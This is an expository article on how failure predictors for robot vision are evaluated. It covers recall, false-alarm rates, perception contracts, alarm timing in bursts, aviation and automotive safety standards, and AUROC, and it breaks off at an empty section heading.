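# Evaluation metrics for failure predictors in robot vision, and what closed-loop safety requires of them

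## What a failure predictor does and how its errors are counted

A failure predictor is a learned component that monitors a robot's vision system and estimates, for each image, how likely the system's output is to be badly wrong. Robots that steer by camera need one because vision software usually fails without any sign of it. For example, a network that estimates the distance to a tree returns a number for every image, and a wrong number looks just like a right one. When the predictor's score is high, the robot can discard the output and do something safer, such as stopping. Researchers have built failure predictors for drones, wheeled robots, taxiing aircraft and robot arms. Evaluating a predictor means counting the failures it misses and the false alarms it raises, and both counts depend on how large a vision error must be to count as a failure.

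### The arrangement

A perception module, now usually a neural network, turns each camera image into an estimate the robot needs, such as a depth map, the robot's own position or the pose of an object. The controller computes the next motion from that estimate. The failure predictor runs alongside them. It takes the same image, sometimes together with the module's output or internal activations, and produces a score, where higher means that failure is more likely. When the score reaches a threshold chosen by the designers, an alarm goes off and a fallback takes over, in which the robot stops, hovers, goes around or hands control to a person.

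*Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) describes a simple case, in which a network called TaxiNet locates a taxiing aircraft relative to the runway's centreline. TaxiNet sometimes mistakes other runway markings for the centreline, and the aircraft then leaves its safe path. Whenever the detector flags an image, a fallback slows the aircraft, and the normal controller takes over again at the first unflagged image.

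Current systems for robot arms have the same structure with more parts. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) computes one risk score from the present image and another from a prediction of what the arm's next motions will lead to. Either score can raise the alarm by crossing its own threshold. Both thresholds are set using successful runs, where a run is one mission or episode from start to finish. The timing of the alarm also matters. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) defines the detection time as the first moment the score reaches the threshold. If the score never reaches it during a run, no alarm is raised.

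None of these predictors can check the output against ground truth, because it is not available at run time. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) lists the indirect methods that remain: comparing the output with another sensor, checking it against known physics, checking its consistency from one image to the next, and inspecting the network's internal workings.

### From image features to a drone in a forest

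Failure predictors are now used with deep networks, but the survey *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) traces the idea to work before deep learning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues presented an early general version, ALERT, in *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (2014). ALERT was an ordinary classifier or regressor that used generic image features, such as colour and texture, to predict how accurate another vision system would be on an image, without running that system.

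Zhang and colleagues gave two reasons to train a separate component to spot a vision system's errors instead of training the system to avoid them. First, some vision systems involve no training. Second, when the output has very many possible values, such as a label for every pixel, knowing that an answer is wrong gives little help in finding the right one. The second reason applies to most robot perception, where the output is a depth map or a pose rather than a yes or no.

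They also scored ALERT with a measure that comes close to addressing safety: using a correct output earned one point, using a wrong one lost half a point, and discarding an output scored zero. When they raised the penalty for wrong outputs far enough, a few missed errors outweighed all the correct outputs, and discarding every image became the better policy. Across six applications, this happened at penalties between 0.67 and 9 times the value of a correct output. A penalty that reflected the harm of a crash would be well above that range.

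Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, applied a failure predictor to a small drone that flew through dense forest with a single forward-facing camera. A computer on the ground built a depth map from the images, used it to score 78 candidate trajectories, each 5 metres long, and sent the best one back to the drone. The failure predictor consisted of two convolutional networks, one for the image and one for optical flow (the apparent motion between frames), followed by a linear support vector machine that gave each frame a score between 0 and 1. For training, Daftry and colleagues mounted a stereo camera pair next to the single camera and treated the stereo depth as ground truth. The training target was the fraction of trajectories that the single-camera system had correctly labelled as clear or as heading for a collision, so a depth error of any size affected the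 target only if it changed a trajectory's label.

Whenever the score rose above 0.5, the drone broke off its plan and made three-second emergency manoeuvres, moving in the image plane without rotating, until the images became reliable again. These manoeuvres were chosen because fast rotation and changes in exposure were known to cause bad depth maps. They kept the drone away from the trees and also produced better images.

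Daftry and colleagues tested the whole system by measuring the distance flown per intervention, where an intervention meant the pilot overriding the controls to prevent a crash. With the predictor, the drone averaged more than 1,000 metres (about eleven minutes at the test speed of 1.5 metres per second). This was clearly further than without it, and the gain was larger where the trees stood closer together. This is the right kind of test because it measures what the robot does, but it shows little about the predictor alone because the distance also depends on the hand-designed manoeuvres. Daftry and colleagues published no recall or false-alarm rate for the threshold they used in flight. For recorded images, they reported a curve of depth error against the share of images kept.

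### Failure as an error above a bound

Every depth map has some error, so defining a failure requires a threshold. From here on, a failure is a perception output whose error exceeds the bound that the controller's designers allowed for. If x̂ is the estimate, x the true value, d a measure of error and τ the bound, the output is a failure when d(x̂, x) > τ and correct otherwise.

Researchers choose d and τ in different ways. *Detecting Pose Estimation Failures via Keypoint Self-Consistency* (Chan, 2026) measures the angle between an object's estimated and true rotation, and counts the estimate as incorrect when that angle exceeds τ degrees. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) labels individual pixels of a depth map as failures when their depth is off by more than 1.0 metre. *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) counts a whole image as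 a failure when fewer than half of its pixels have a depth within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth.

A model can have nearly the same average accuracy on two sets of images but fail far more often on one of them. Jiang and colleagues found that MoGe-3, a recent depth model, gets an average of 92.6% of pixels right by this measure on KITTI and 92.7% on ETH3D, two standard image sets. It fails on 0.3% of the images in KITTI and 5.5% of those in ETH3D, about eighteen times the rate.

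Chan points out that raising the bound τ can only lower the failure rate, and also changes which examples the predictor has to find, and so how well it appears to do. Zhang and colleagues had faced the same difficulty. Under a strict standard for a "good enough" output, most outputs are wrong and ALERT has plenty to catch, while under a lax one the vision system may as well use every output. They chose a standard under which 65% of images counted as correct, and admitted that this was perhaps an optimistic view of the vision systems of the day.

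For a robot, the bound on perception error should depend on how much error the controller can tolerate. A one-metre error that is harmless over an open field can be fatal between trees. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), which also studies aircraft taxiing, shows that an aircraft can remain safe from some positions that prediction error alone would classify as unsafe, so choosing the bound requires an analysis of the whole closed loop. A perception contract would supply the bound by stating a limit on perception error under which the closed loop has been proved safe.

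### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Many published monitors flag inputs that differ from the training data, a task known as out-of-distribution detection, instead of detecting failure itself. They do this because networks perform better on average on images like those they trained on. But a network can still fail on an image similar to its training data or succeed on one that is different.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured how well a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch a network's errors. They took three standard image sets as the familiar data and paired each with nine unfamiliar sets: three with new kinds of object, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three with adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make the network fail. With two network designs, this made 54 scenarios.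 They could simulate the perfect detector because they knew which images were unfamiliar.

The perfect detector of unfamiliar images missed many errors. Even with new kinds of object, where every unfamiliar image is an error by definition, the median share of errors caught was below 93%, because the networks also made mistakes on familiar images. For altered and adversarial images the share was lower still, and the detector also rejected many correct outputs. One of the networks kept an accuracy of about 80% on images brightened by a factor of two, so rejecting all of those as unfamiliar would discard four correct answers for every error caught. Even the most familiar images can produce errors. A network misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on.

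The experiments used small photographs and no robot, and the 93% probably overstates the perfect detector's performance. That figure depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. If a network is right on 93.7% of 10,000 familiar images, it makes 630 errors. If the test also includes 10,000 images of new objects, each of which counts as an error, the perfect detector catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. With only 100 images of new objects, which is closer to an ordinary day's driving or flying, it catches 100 of 730, or 14%.

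Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. The monitors ranked differently at catching errors than at catching unfamiliar images, and the one that caught the largest share of errors did not stand out at catching unfamiliar images. Anyone who chooses a robot's monitor by its out-of-distribution score may therefore choose the wrong one.

Uncertainty is distinct from both unfamiliarity and failure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that labels an aeroplane with high confidence because the plane shares some feature that separates cats from dogs. An ambiguous but familiar picture can leave the same classifier undecided. Unfamiliarity and uncertainty may both be useful evidence of failure, and many failure predictors use them as inputs, but failures are still counted by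 whether the output was wrong.

### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Once failure is defined and the predictor's threshold is set, every image falls into one of four groups. Suppose a robot processes 100,000 images at 10 per second, which takes a little under three hours, and 1,000 of the outputs are failures. The predictor raises an alarm on 95% of the failures and 10% of the correct outputs.

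| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 950 caught | 50 missed | 1,000 |
| Correct output | 9,900 false alarms | 89,100 used | 99,000 |
| Total | 10,850 | 89,150 | 100,000 |

The rates in common use are all ratios of numbers in this table. They differ in what they divide by.

| Rate | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (share of outputs that are failures) | 1,000 / 100,000 | 1% |
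| Recall (share of failures that raise an alarm) | 950 / 1,000 | 95% |
| Missed-failure rate (one minus recall) | 50 / 1,000 | 5% |
| False-alarm rate (share of correct outputs that raise an alarm) | 9,900 / 99,000 | 10% |
| Precision (share of alarms that are true) | 950 / 10,850 | 8.8% |
| Coverage (share of outputs used) | 89,150 / 100,000 | 89.15% |
| Selective risk (share of failures among outputs used) | 50 / 89,150 | 0.056% |
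| Undetected-failure probability (prevalence times missed-failure rate) | 50 / 100,000 | 0.05% |

Recall and the false-alarm rate make up the operating point. With a lower threshold, the predictor catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. The false-alarm rate is called the false-positive rate in papers that treat failures as the positive class.

A predictor with 95% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate has low precision here because there are 99 correct outputs for every failure. More than nine in ten of its alarms are false. The 9,900 false alarms over 10,000 seconds average about one per second. They would come in bunches, since neighbouring images look alike, but a drone that hovered at each one would still hardly get anywhere.

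Precision also depends heavily on prevalence, which the operating point leaves out. With prevalence π, recall r and false-alarm rate f, precision is πr / (πr + (1 − π)f). Liu and colleagues tested their monitor on robot policies that are far from reliable; one of them failed on 51.6% of its runs. At that prevalence, with the same 95% recall and 10% false-alarm rate, about 91% of alarms would be true. The same predictor would have lower precision on a robot fit for deployment, because that robot would fail less often.

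A reported recall may not be recall as defined above. Rabiee and Biswas report a recall of 0.87 and a precision of 0.63 for their predictor on a depth network in a simulated city. The same table gives a recall of 0.50 for a rival method that reruns the network with random units switched off, although they say this method flags almost nothing. Its recall as defined above would be close to zero. The numbers make sense if each is an average over the two classes, since catching none of the failures and accepting all of the correct outputs would average to 0.50. On that reading, the reported figures imply that about 2.5% of the pixels were failures, and that Rabiee and Biswas's predictor caught roughly 80% of them at a false-alarm rate of about 5%. About 27% of its alarms were true. That is a respectable result, but a safety engineer who took 0.87 as the share of failures caught would expect the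 predictor to miss 13% of them instead of 20%.

All of these numbers also change if the error bound that defines a failure changes. Suppose the 1,000 failures in the example are depth estimates more than 1.0 metre off, and the engineers then learn that the controller tolerates only 0.5 metres. Another 2,000 outputs have errors between the two bounds, and 30% of them had raised an alarm. The images, the scores, the threshold and the 10,850 alarms stay the same, but there are now 3,000 failures, of which 1,550 raise an alarm. Recall drops from 95% to about 52%, and the undetected-failure probability rises from 0.05% to 1.45%. Because 600 former false alarms now count as true ones, precision rises from 8.8% to 14.3% and the false-alarm rate falls to 9.6%, so both appear to improve even though 29 times as many failures go undetected.

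## What a closed-loop safety argument needs from the predictor

A safety argument for a camera-steered robot has to show, with some stated probability, that the robot will complete a whole run without harming anyone. Recall and the false-alarm rate describe single images, so to use them in such an argument, engineers have to know how a vision error on one image affects the robot's motion and how long the robot can act on that error before it is too late to recover.

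### Perception contracts

Engineers can prove a lot about a controller whose inputs are accurate, because they have equations for how an aircraft responds to its controls and can use them to compute every position the aircraft could reach. They have no such equations for a neural network that processes images of a runway, so a perception contract replaces the network in the proof with a limit on how wrong its output may be.

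*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a contract as a map M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates. The map must satisfy two conditions. Conformance means that the perception module's output in state x lies in M(x) under all the lighting and weather conditions covered. Correctness means that the closed loop would stay safe even if an adversary chose the estimate from M(x) at every step. If both conditions hold for every state the system can reach, the real system is safe. The reachable states depend on the perception errors, but the argument is not circular, because it can start from a crude outer estimate of those states and then use the contract to prove a much stronger result.

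Li and colleagues applied the method to an aircraft that lands by camera from 2,300 metres out, and to a drone that flies through a series of gates. In both cases M(x) is a ball whose centre and radius change with the state, so the bound τ on perception error depends on where the vehicle is. Their algorithm narrows the range of conditions until either the proof succeeds or the algorithm finds a counterexample. A low sun was one of the conditions that could make the system unsafe.

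The proof shows that the system is safe if every estimate lies in M(x). If an estimate falls even slightly outside M(x), the proof guarantees nothing. The robot may still be fine, but its controller is acting on an input that nobody has analysed, and the result could be anything from a slight wobble to a collision.

The safety guarantee can sometimes be recovered after the estimates violate the contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses a one-step version of the contract, under which any permitted estimate keeps a robot that starts in a safe set R inside R at the next step. If the robot is in R when the estimates satisfy the contract again, the proof applies from that moment. An alarm therefore has to come while the fallback can still keep the robot in R or bring it back there.

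Li and colleagues can only estimate by sampling how often a real perception module violates its contract. If a fraction p̂ of n independent samples conform, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true fraction is at least p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n). With about 23,000 samples, all of them inside the contract, an engineer could be 99% confident that at least 99% of outputs conform. The inequality requires a contract fixed before the samples are drawn, but the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples, so a careful engineer would check it on fresh ones. The remaining 1% matches the prevalence in the earlier example, where 1,000 of 100,000 outputs were failures. A system whose contract was tested to this standard would still need something to catch those failures.

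The contract can't do this because checking whether an estimate lies in M(x) requires the true state x, which the robot doesn't know. Miao and colleagues try to solve this by training a model to infer the set of states that could have produced the estimate. The controller then acts as if the most dangerous of those states were the true one. They tested this on 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which the original system had become unsafe. The correction kept 33 of them safe and lengthened the corrected trips by only 2.8% on average. Miao and colleagues suggest that the other 12 failed because the learned sets did not always contain the true state, which would be equivalent to a missed failure.

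### Bounding the probability of harm

Consider any run that ends in harm. Perhaps a contract violation occurred and no alarm came in time. If every violation did raise an alarm in time, then either the fallback failed after an alarm, or the harm happened while the normal controller was working with estimates inside the contract. Every harmful run fits at least one of these descriptions, which gives an upper bound:

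P(harm) ≤ P(harm although the contract holds) + P(violation with no alarm in time) + P(alarm, then the fallback fails)

All four probabilities are per run. The bound doesn't assume that the events are independent, and it overestimates the risk when they overlap.

If the proof described the world perfectly, the probability of harm while the contract holds would be zero. In practice, a gust can exceed the modelled wind, or a worn brake can take longer than modelled to stop the vehicle. A better failure predictor would not prevent either problem. Harm can also occur if, after an alarm, the normal controller takes over again from a state that the proof does not cover. In the taxiing system described earlier, it takes over at the first unflagged image, wherever the aircraft is by then.

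Missed failures count toward the probability that a violation occurs without an alarm in time. Using this probability as a bound on harm is pessimistic because it treats every such violation as an accident. Engineers could multiply it by the chance that such a violation leads to harm, but they would need evidence for that chance from outside the proof, such as crash statistics from a simulator.

The predictor also affects how often the fallback fails, because every alarm, true or false, triggers a fallback that could fail. Lowering the threshold to catch more violations therefore adds to the risk from the fallback.

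The predictor must keep the probability of an undetected failure during a run low, keep the number of false alarms per hour below some limit, and raise the alarm before recovery becomes impossible. It must do all three at the same threshold, because the robot operates with only one. A predictor that misses few failures at a threshold of 0.3 and raises few false alarms at 0.7 may have no usable threshold.

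### From images to hours and runs

Cameras produce so many images that small rates become large counts. With φ images per second, prevalence π, recall r and false-alarm rate f, the expected counts per hour are:

undetected failures = 3,600 × φ × π × (1 − r)

false alarms = 3,600 × φ × (1 − π) × f

The example robot processes 10 images per second, or 36,000 an hour. If 1% of the outputs are failures and the predictor has 95% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, then each hour the robot uses 18 failed outputs without an alarm and gets about 3,560 false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1%, which would look excellent in most published comparisons, still leaves about 356 false alarms an hour.

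| False-alarm rate | False-alarm images per hour | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,564 | 1 second |
| 1% | 356 | 10 seconds |
| 0.1% | 36 | 1.7 minutes |
| 0.01% | 3.6 | 17 minutes |
| 0.0028% | 1 | 1 hour |

At a fixed error rate per image, a faster camera produces more errors per minute. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a network to draw a region around each camera estimate of a landing pad's position that should contain the true position. On test data, the pad was outside the region less than 0.2% of the time. Their camera took 60 images per second, so an error rate of 0.2% would mean about seven errors a minute. A real quadcopter that used these regions landed safely, while one without them did not. Isolated errors may well have done no harm there, but a 0.2% error rate is too high for a safety argument that needs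 the region to contain the pad in every image of a long flight.

Going from a per-image probability to a per-run probability is harder. The example run has 100,000 images, each with a 0.05% chance of being an undetected failure. If the images were independent, practically every run would contain at least one undetected failure, because the chance of a run with none would be 0.9995 to the power of 100,000, or about 2 in 10²².

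Images are not independent. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to avoid assuming that they are, which is to require confidence 1 − α/T at each of the T steps in a run. The risks at each step add up to at most α, so the whole run has confidence of at least 1 − α, however the errors are related. For a 1% chance of any undetected failure in 100,000 images, this method limits the chance per image to one in ten million. If 1% of images are failures, the predictor needs a recall of 99.999%.

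Geng and colleagues point out that these per-step bounds become too conservative to use as runs get longer. Newer methods treat a whole recorded run as one sample and estimate an error bound that holds at every step of a new run with probability 1 − α. Geng and colleagues let the bound vary with the robot's state because perception errors also vary with it. For example, images blur at high speed, and lidar beams reflect badly at some angles. In tests on a simulated car climbing a hill and a one-tenth-scale racing car, their bounds gave much smaller sets of reachable states than bounds that varied only with time. The drawback of using whole runs is that 100,000 images from one flight count as a single sample.

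### Bursts and delay

Blur or glare that causes a failure usually affects the next image as well. Suppose the 1,000 failures in the example come in 40 bursts of 25 images, each lasting 2.5 seconds. The predictor still misses 50 failed images and has 95% recall, but the effect on the robot depends on where in the bursts the misses fall.

It also depends on how quickly the alarm has to come. Suppose a drone is flying at 1.5 metres per second, the speed in Daftry and colleagues' forest tests, toward a branch 2 metres away that is missing from its depth map. If it needs 0.75 metres to stop, it must start braking within 1.25 metres, or 0.83 seconds. If processing the image and switching controllers take a third of a second, the alarm has to come within half a second of the start of the burst.

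| Where the 50 missed images fall | Bursts with a late or missing alarm | Longest time without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The first one or two images of every burst | 0 of 40 | 0.2 seconds |
| The first ten images of five bursts | 5 of 40 | 1 second |
| Two complete bursts | 2 of 40 | 2.5 seconds |

Recall is the same in all three rows, but the collision risk differs. If the misses are spread over all the bursts, the drone has time to stop every time. If they make up two complete bursts, the drone twice flies 3.75 metres on bad depth maps and may hit the branch. Five alarms that each come a second late are even worse for this drone, because they create five chances of a collision instead of two.

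The effect of missing a failure in the middle of a burst depends on the fallback. A miss would not affect a drone that hovers for three seconds after each alarm, but a system that returns control at the first unflagged image would immediately use a failed output again.

Counting bursts instead of failed images also makes the safety target easier to meet, because the predictor needs to raise only one early enough alarm per burst. To keep the chance of missing any burst to at most 1% in a run with 40 bursts, the predictor may miss each burst with a probability of at most 0.025%. This is still demanding, but the corresponding limit for each failed image was 0.001%.

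Researchers already score monitors for other kinds of sequence this way. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that read a language model's output as it appears. It measures the share of safe sequences that trigger any alarm, the share of unsafe sequences that do, and the average delay before a correct alarm. In its tests on mathematical reasoning, more complex monitors could catch more of the wrong answers, but simple thresholds raised the alarm earlier.

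Their average delay can mislead because it covers only the unsafe sequences that the monitor catches. In the drone example, a predictor that misses two bursts entirely has an average delay of zero over the other 38. One that misses the first image or two of every burst has an average delay of 0.125 seconds, so it looks slower even though it is safer. The predictor that raises five alarms one second late also averages 0.125 seconds. A more useful figure for a safety argument is the share of all bursts in which the predictor raises an alarm before the deadline, counting a missing alarm as late.

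If a robot runs for nearly three hours, the share of safe runs with any false alarm would be close to 100% for almost every predictor, because even a good one will probably raise at least one false alarm in that time. False alarms per hour is more informative.

### Requiring several alarms in a row

One way to reduce false alarms is to trigger the fallback only after k consecutive images score above the threshold. If scores were independent across images, this would reduce a false-alarm rate of f to f^k. With k = 3, the example's rate would fall from 10% to 0.1%, and its false alarms would fall from 3,560 an hour to about 36.

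The main drawback is delay. The alarm can now come no earlier than the third image of a burst, 0.2 seconds after the burst starts, and with 95% recall on each image it comes after 0.23 seconds on average. The drone has half a second, which covers the first six images. About 1.4% of bursts would not have three consecutive detections among those six, so with 40 bursts per run, roughly one alarm would be late every two runs. When a single detection was enough, an alarm was late only if the predictor missed all six images, which would almost never happen if images were independent.

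Recall per image also falls, from 95% to about 79%, because the first two images of each burst can rarely raise an alarm and each later one needs three detections in a row. The rule does less harm than this drop suggests, since nearly every burst still raises an alarm, though occasionally a late one. A failure that lasts only one or two images would usually go undetected.

Assuming independence overstates the rule's benefit most for false alarms, which tend to come in bunches because neighbouring images look alike. If each bunch has ten images, requiring three alarms in a row removes the first two and leaves the other eight. The number of false-alarm images falls by a fifth, from about 3,560 an hour to 2,850, but the fallback still starts about 356 times an hour. Suppressing these bunches entirely would require eleven alarms in a row. The earliest possible alarm would then come one second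 into a burst, when the drone would be half a metre from the branch and need 0.75 metres to stop.

Dependence can also hurt detection. A predictor that repeatedly flags two images and then misses one has a recall of 67% but never produces three alarms in a row. Requiring three alarms among the last five images allows for such gaps, but it raises false alarms from 36 to about 305 an hour in the independent case. None of these rules detects a burst in which the predictor raises no alarms.

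To choose between such rules, engineers need recordings in their original order. They can estimate recall and false-alarm rate per image from a test set of shuffled images, or of single images picked from different drives, but they can't tell from it how alarms follow one another.

### How false alarms cause harm

False alarms add to the bound on harm, as missed failures do, because each one can start a fallback that itself fails. With bunches of ten, the example robot starts its fallback about 990 times per run on false alarms and 40 times on true ones. If the fallback fails once in every 10,000 uses, about one run in ten will include a failed fallback, and nearly all of these failures will follow false alarms. The fallback may be more reliable when perception is working, but it would have to be about 25 times more reliable for false alarms to cause no more failed fallbacks than true ones.

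Stopping isn't always safe, though people often assume it is. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with a person, and concludes that no response is safe in every situation. A car that brakes hard on a clear road may be hit from behind. A drone that abandons a landing because of a false alarm uses up battery, and after enough abandoned landings it may be unable to reach a safe place to land.

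People also react to false alarms by switching the alarm off, raising its threshold or building in a delay. Uber built such a delay into the software of the automated test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that when the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. Uber told investigators that it had added this "action suppression" because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The operator got no warning when the delay began.

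The car's sensors first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour, but suppressed braking for one second, in which the car covered about 19 metres. The software then sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been looking down toward a phone, took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

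The delay was one of several causes. By the time it began, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe. The NTSB also criticised the company's safety culture and its poor oversight of operators. Uber's designers had accepted the one-second delay to reduce needless reactions, and counted on the operator to cover it. Designers who require several alarms in a row from a failure predictor make the same trade between delay and needless reactions, although the predictor's alarm concerns the perception output rather than an obstacle.

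Earlier in the timeline, the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle, between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change it discarded the object's tracking history and predicted the path afresh. A counter that resets to zero whenever one image scores below the alarm threshold has a similar weakness, because brief dips in the score can keep delaying the response.

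### Aircraft navigation

Aviation has worked with all three demands for decades. A satellite navigation receiver estimates an aircraft's position, and a monitoring system has to warn the crew when the error is too large. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets an alert limit, the largest tolerable position error, which corresponds to the bound τ. Time to alert is how long the warning may take, and integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without a warning within that time. Continuity risk is the probability that the service is interrupted unexpectedly during an operation, for example by a false alarm.

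The *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) Service Definition Document* (2023), from the EU's space agency, EUSPA, lists the ICAO requirements. EGNOS is the European system that corrects GPS signals and warns of errors in them.

| Operation | Horizontal alert limit | Time to alert | Integrity risk | Continuity risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| En route over oceans | 7.4 km | 5 minutes | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ per hour |
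| Approach without vertical guidance | 556 m | 10 seconds | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Category I precision approach | 40 m | 6 seconds | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach | 8 × 10⁻⁶ per 15 seconds |

The requirements differ from the usual metrics for failure predictors in several ways. They are stated per hour or per approach, so they don't need to be converted from a rate per measurement. The limits on error and delay tighten as the aircraft gets closer to the ground. A system also has to meet every requirement in a row of the table at once. An attachment to *Annex 10 — Aeronautical Communications*, the ICAO volume that contains these standards, derives the integrity and continuity objectives from a risk tree, which is similar to the three-term bound but more detailed.

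EUSPA also explains how to interpret a related limit on vertical errors when part of the system has failed. The probability combines the chance that a given failure occurs with the chance that a monitor detects it. Multiplying prevalence by the missed-failure rate combines occurrence and detection in a similar way. EUSPA adds that a single fault is typically likely enough to make a monitor necessary.

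The continuity requirement for a Category I approach, in which the pilot may descend to 60 metres before seeing the runway, allows one interruption in about 520 hours. Even with its false-alarm rate cut to 1%, the example robot has 356 false-alarm images every hour. Its undetected failures are harder to compare, because EUSPA calls information hazardously misleading only if an intolerable error persists beyond the time to alert. That time is six seconds on a Category I approach, so none of the robot's 2.5-second bursts would count. The drone heading for a branch has only half a second, so the robot's designers must work out their own time limit rather than use aviation's.

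EGNOS meets the integrity requirement but not the continuity requirement. In the core of its service area, EUSPA commits only to a continuity risk below 10⁻⁴ per 15 seconds, which is 12.5 times the ICAO figure, and in some regions the risk is above 10⁻³. ICAO's guidance still allows authorities to publish approach procedures if they manage the interruptions in other ways, for example by not letting flights be planned around satellite navigation alone. In practice, then, aviation accepts more interruptions than the requirement allows, but not more undetected errors. This is reasonable for an aircraft that can go around or navigate by other means, but less so for a robot with one camera and no other way of finding its position.

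### Faults in cars

ISO 26262, a standard car makers use for electronic faults, has counterparts to recall and to the alarm deadline. Diagnostic coverage, the counterpart to recall, is the share of a component's failure rate that a safety mechanism detects or controls. If a component fails dangerously λ times per hour and the diagnostic coverage is c, then λ(1 − c) dangerous failures per hour remain, just as π(1 − r) of a robot's images are undetected failures. The alarm deadline corresponds to the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. Detection and reaction must both finish within this interval, and part of it passes before the next check. Semiconductor Engineering's glossary *ISO 26262* defines the time between checks as the diagnostic test interval. For a predictor that scores every image at 10 images per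 second, the diagnostic test interval is a tenth of a second.

The comparison with hardware diagnostics has limits. *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO, 2018) addresses hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. A depth network can misestimate the distance to a tree while running as its programmers intended on fault-free hardware, and a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of that kind. Hardware engineers can also often inject a known fault into a circuit and check whether the diagnostic catches it, but a perception module can fail on scenes that nobody has thought to test, where a predictor's recall may be much lower than on the test set.

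Many failure predictors take the same image as the perception module they monitor, so glare or a dirty lens can mislead both at once. ISO illustrates this problem with a system that compares two temperature sensors and reports a fault if they differ by 5 °C or more. If one cause makes both sensors wrong in the same way, they still agree and the system reports no fault. In the burst example, a shared cause like this could explain the two bursts that pass without a single alarm. Requiring more alarms in a row would not help with those bursts, and lowering the threshold might not either, if the predictor scores those images as low as ones the module gets right.

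## AUROC and what it implies about missed failures and false alarms

Researchers often want to compare failure predictors using a measure that doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. The most familiar is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. AUROC was the most common measure for binary classifiers at the health conference and second to accuracy at the other two.

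A safety argument depends on a predictor's recall and false-alarm rate at one threshold, and AUROC only loosely constrains those two rates. A low AUROC can prove that a predictor misses a safety target, but even an AUROC of 0.99 is rarely enough to prove that it meets one.

### A curve from ten images

Suppose a predictor scores ten images, and the vision system fails on five of them. The table lists the images from highest to lowest score. Each row gives the recall and false-alarm rate with the threshold at that image's score, so that this image and all those above it raise an alarm.

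| Score | Output | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | failure | 20% | 0% |
| 0.91 | failure | 40% | 0% |
| 0.84 | correct | 40% | 20% |
| 0.76 | failure | 60% | 20% |
| 0.65 | failure | 80% | 20% |
| 0.52 | correct | 80% | 40% |
| 0.41 | correct | 80% | 60% |
| 0.33 | failure | 100% | 60% |
| 0.20 | correct | 100% | 80% |
| 0.08 | correct | 100% | 100% |

The ROC curve plots these pairs, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is too high for any alarm. As the threshold falls, the curve moves up 20 percentage points for each failure that raises an alarm and right 20 points for each correct output that does. It ends at the top right, where every image raises an alarm.

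The area under the ROC curve divides into five vertical strips, one for each correct output. Each strip is 0.2 wide, and its height is the recall at that point. The heights are 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1, which add up to 4.0, so the area is 0.2 × 4.0 = 0.80.

The height of a strip is also the share of failures that score higher than that correct output. Averaging the heights therefore gives the probability that a random failure scores higher than a random correct output. Counting pairs gives the same answer. There are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of a failure and a correct output, and the failure scores higher in 20 of them. If the scores tie, the curve moves diagonally and the pair counts half. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (Sameni, 2025) proves the general result for continuous scores. A predictor that cannot distinguish failures from correct outputs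 has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every failure above every correct output has an AUROC of 1.

Researchers can also compute AUROC over whole runs. *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector for robot arms, assigns each run its highest score at any moment, because a single score above the threshold is enough to cause a false alarm in a successful run. Longer runs have more chances to reach a high score, so AUROC computed this way can be too high if failed runs last longer than successful ones.

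### What leaves AUROC unchanged

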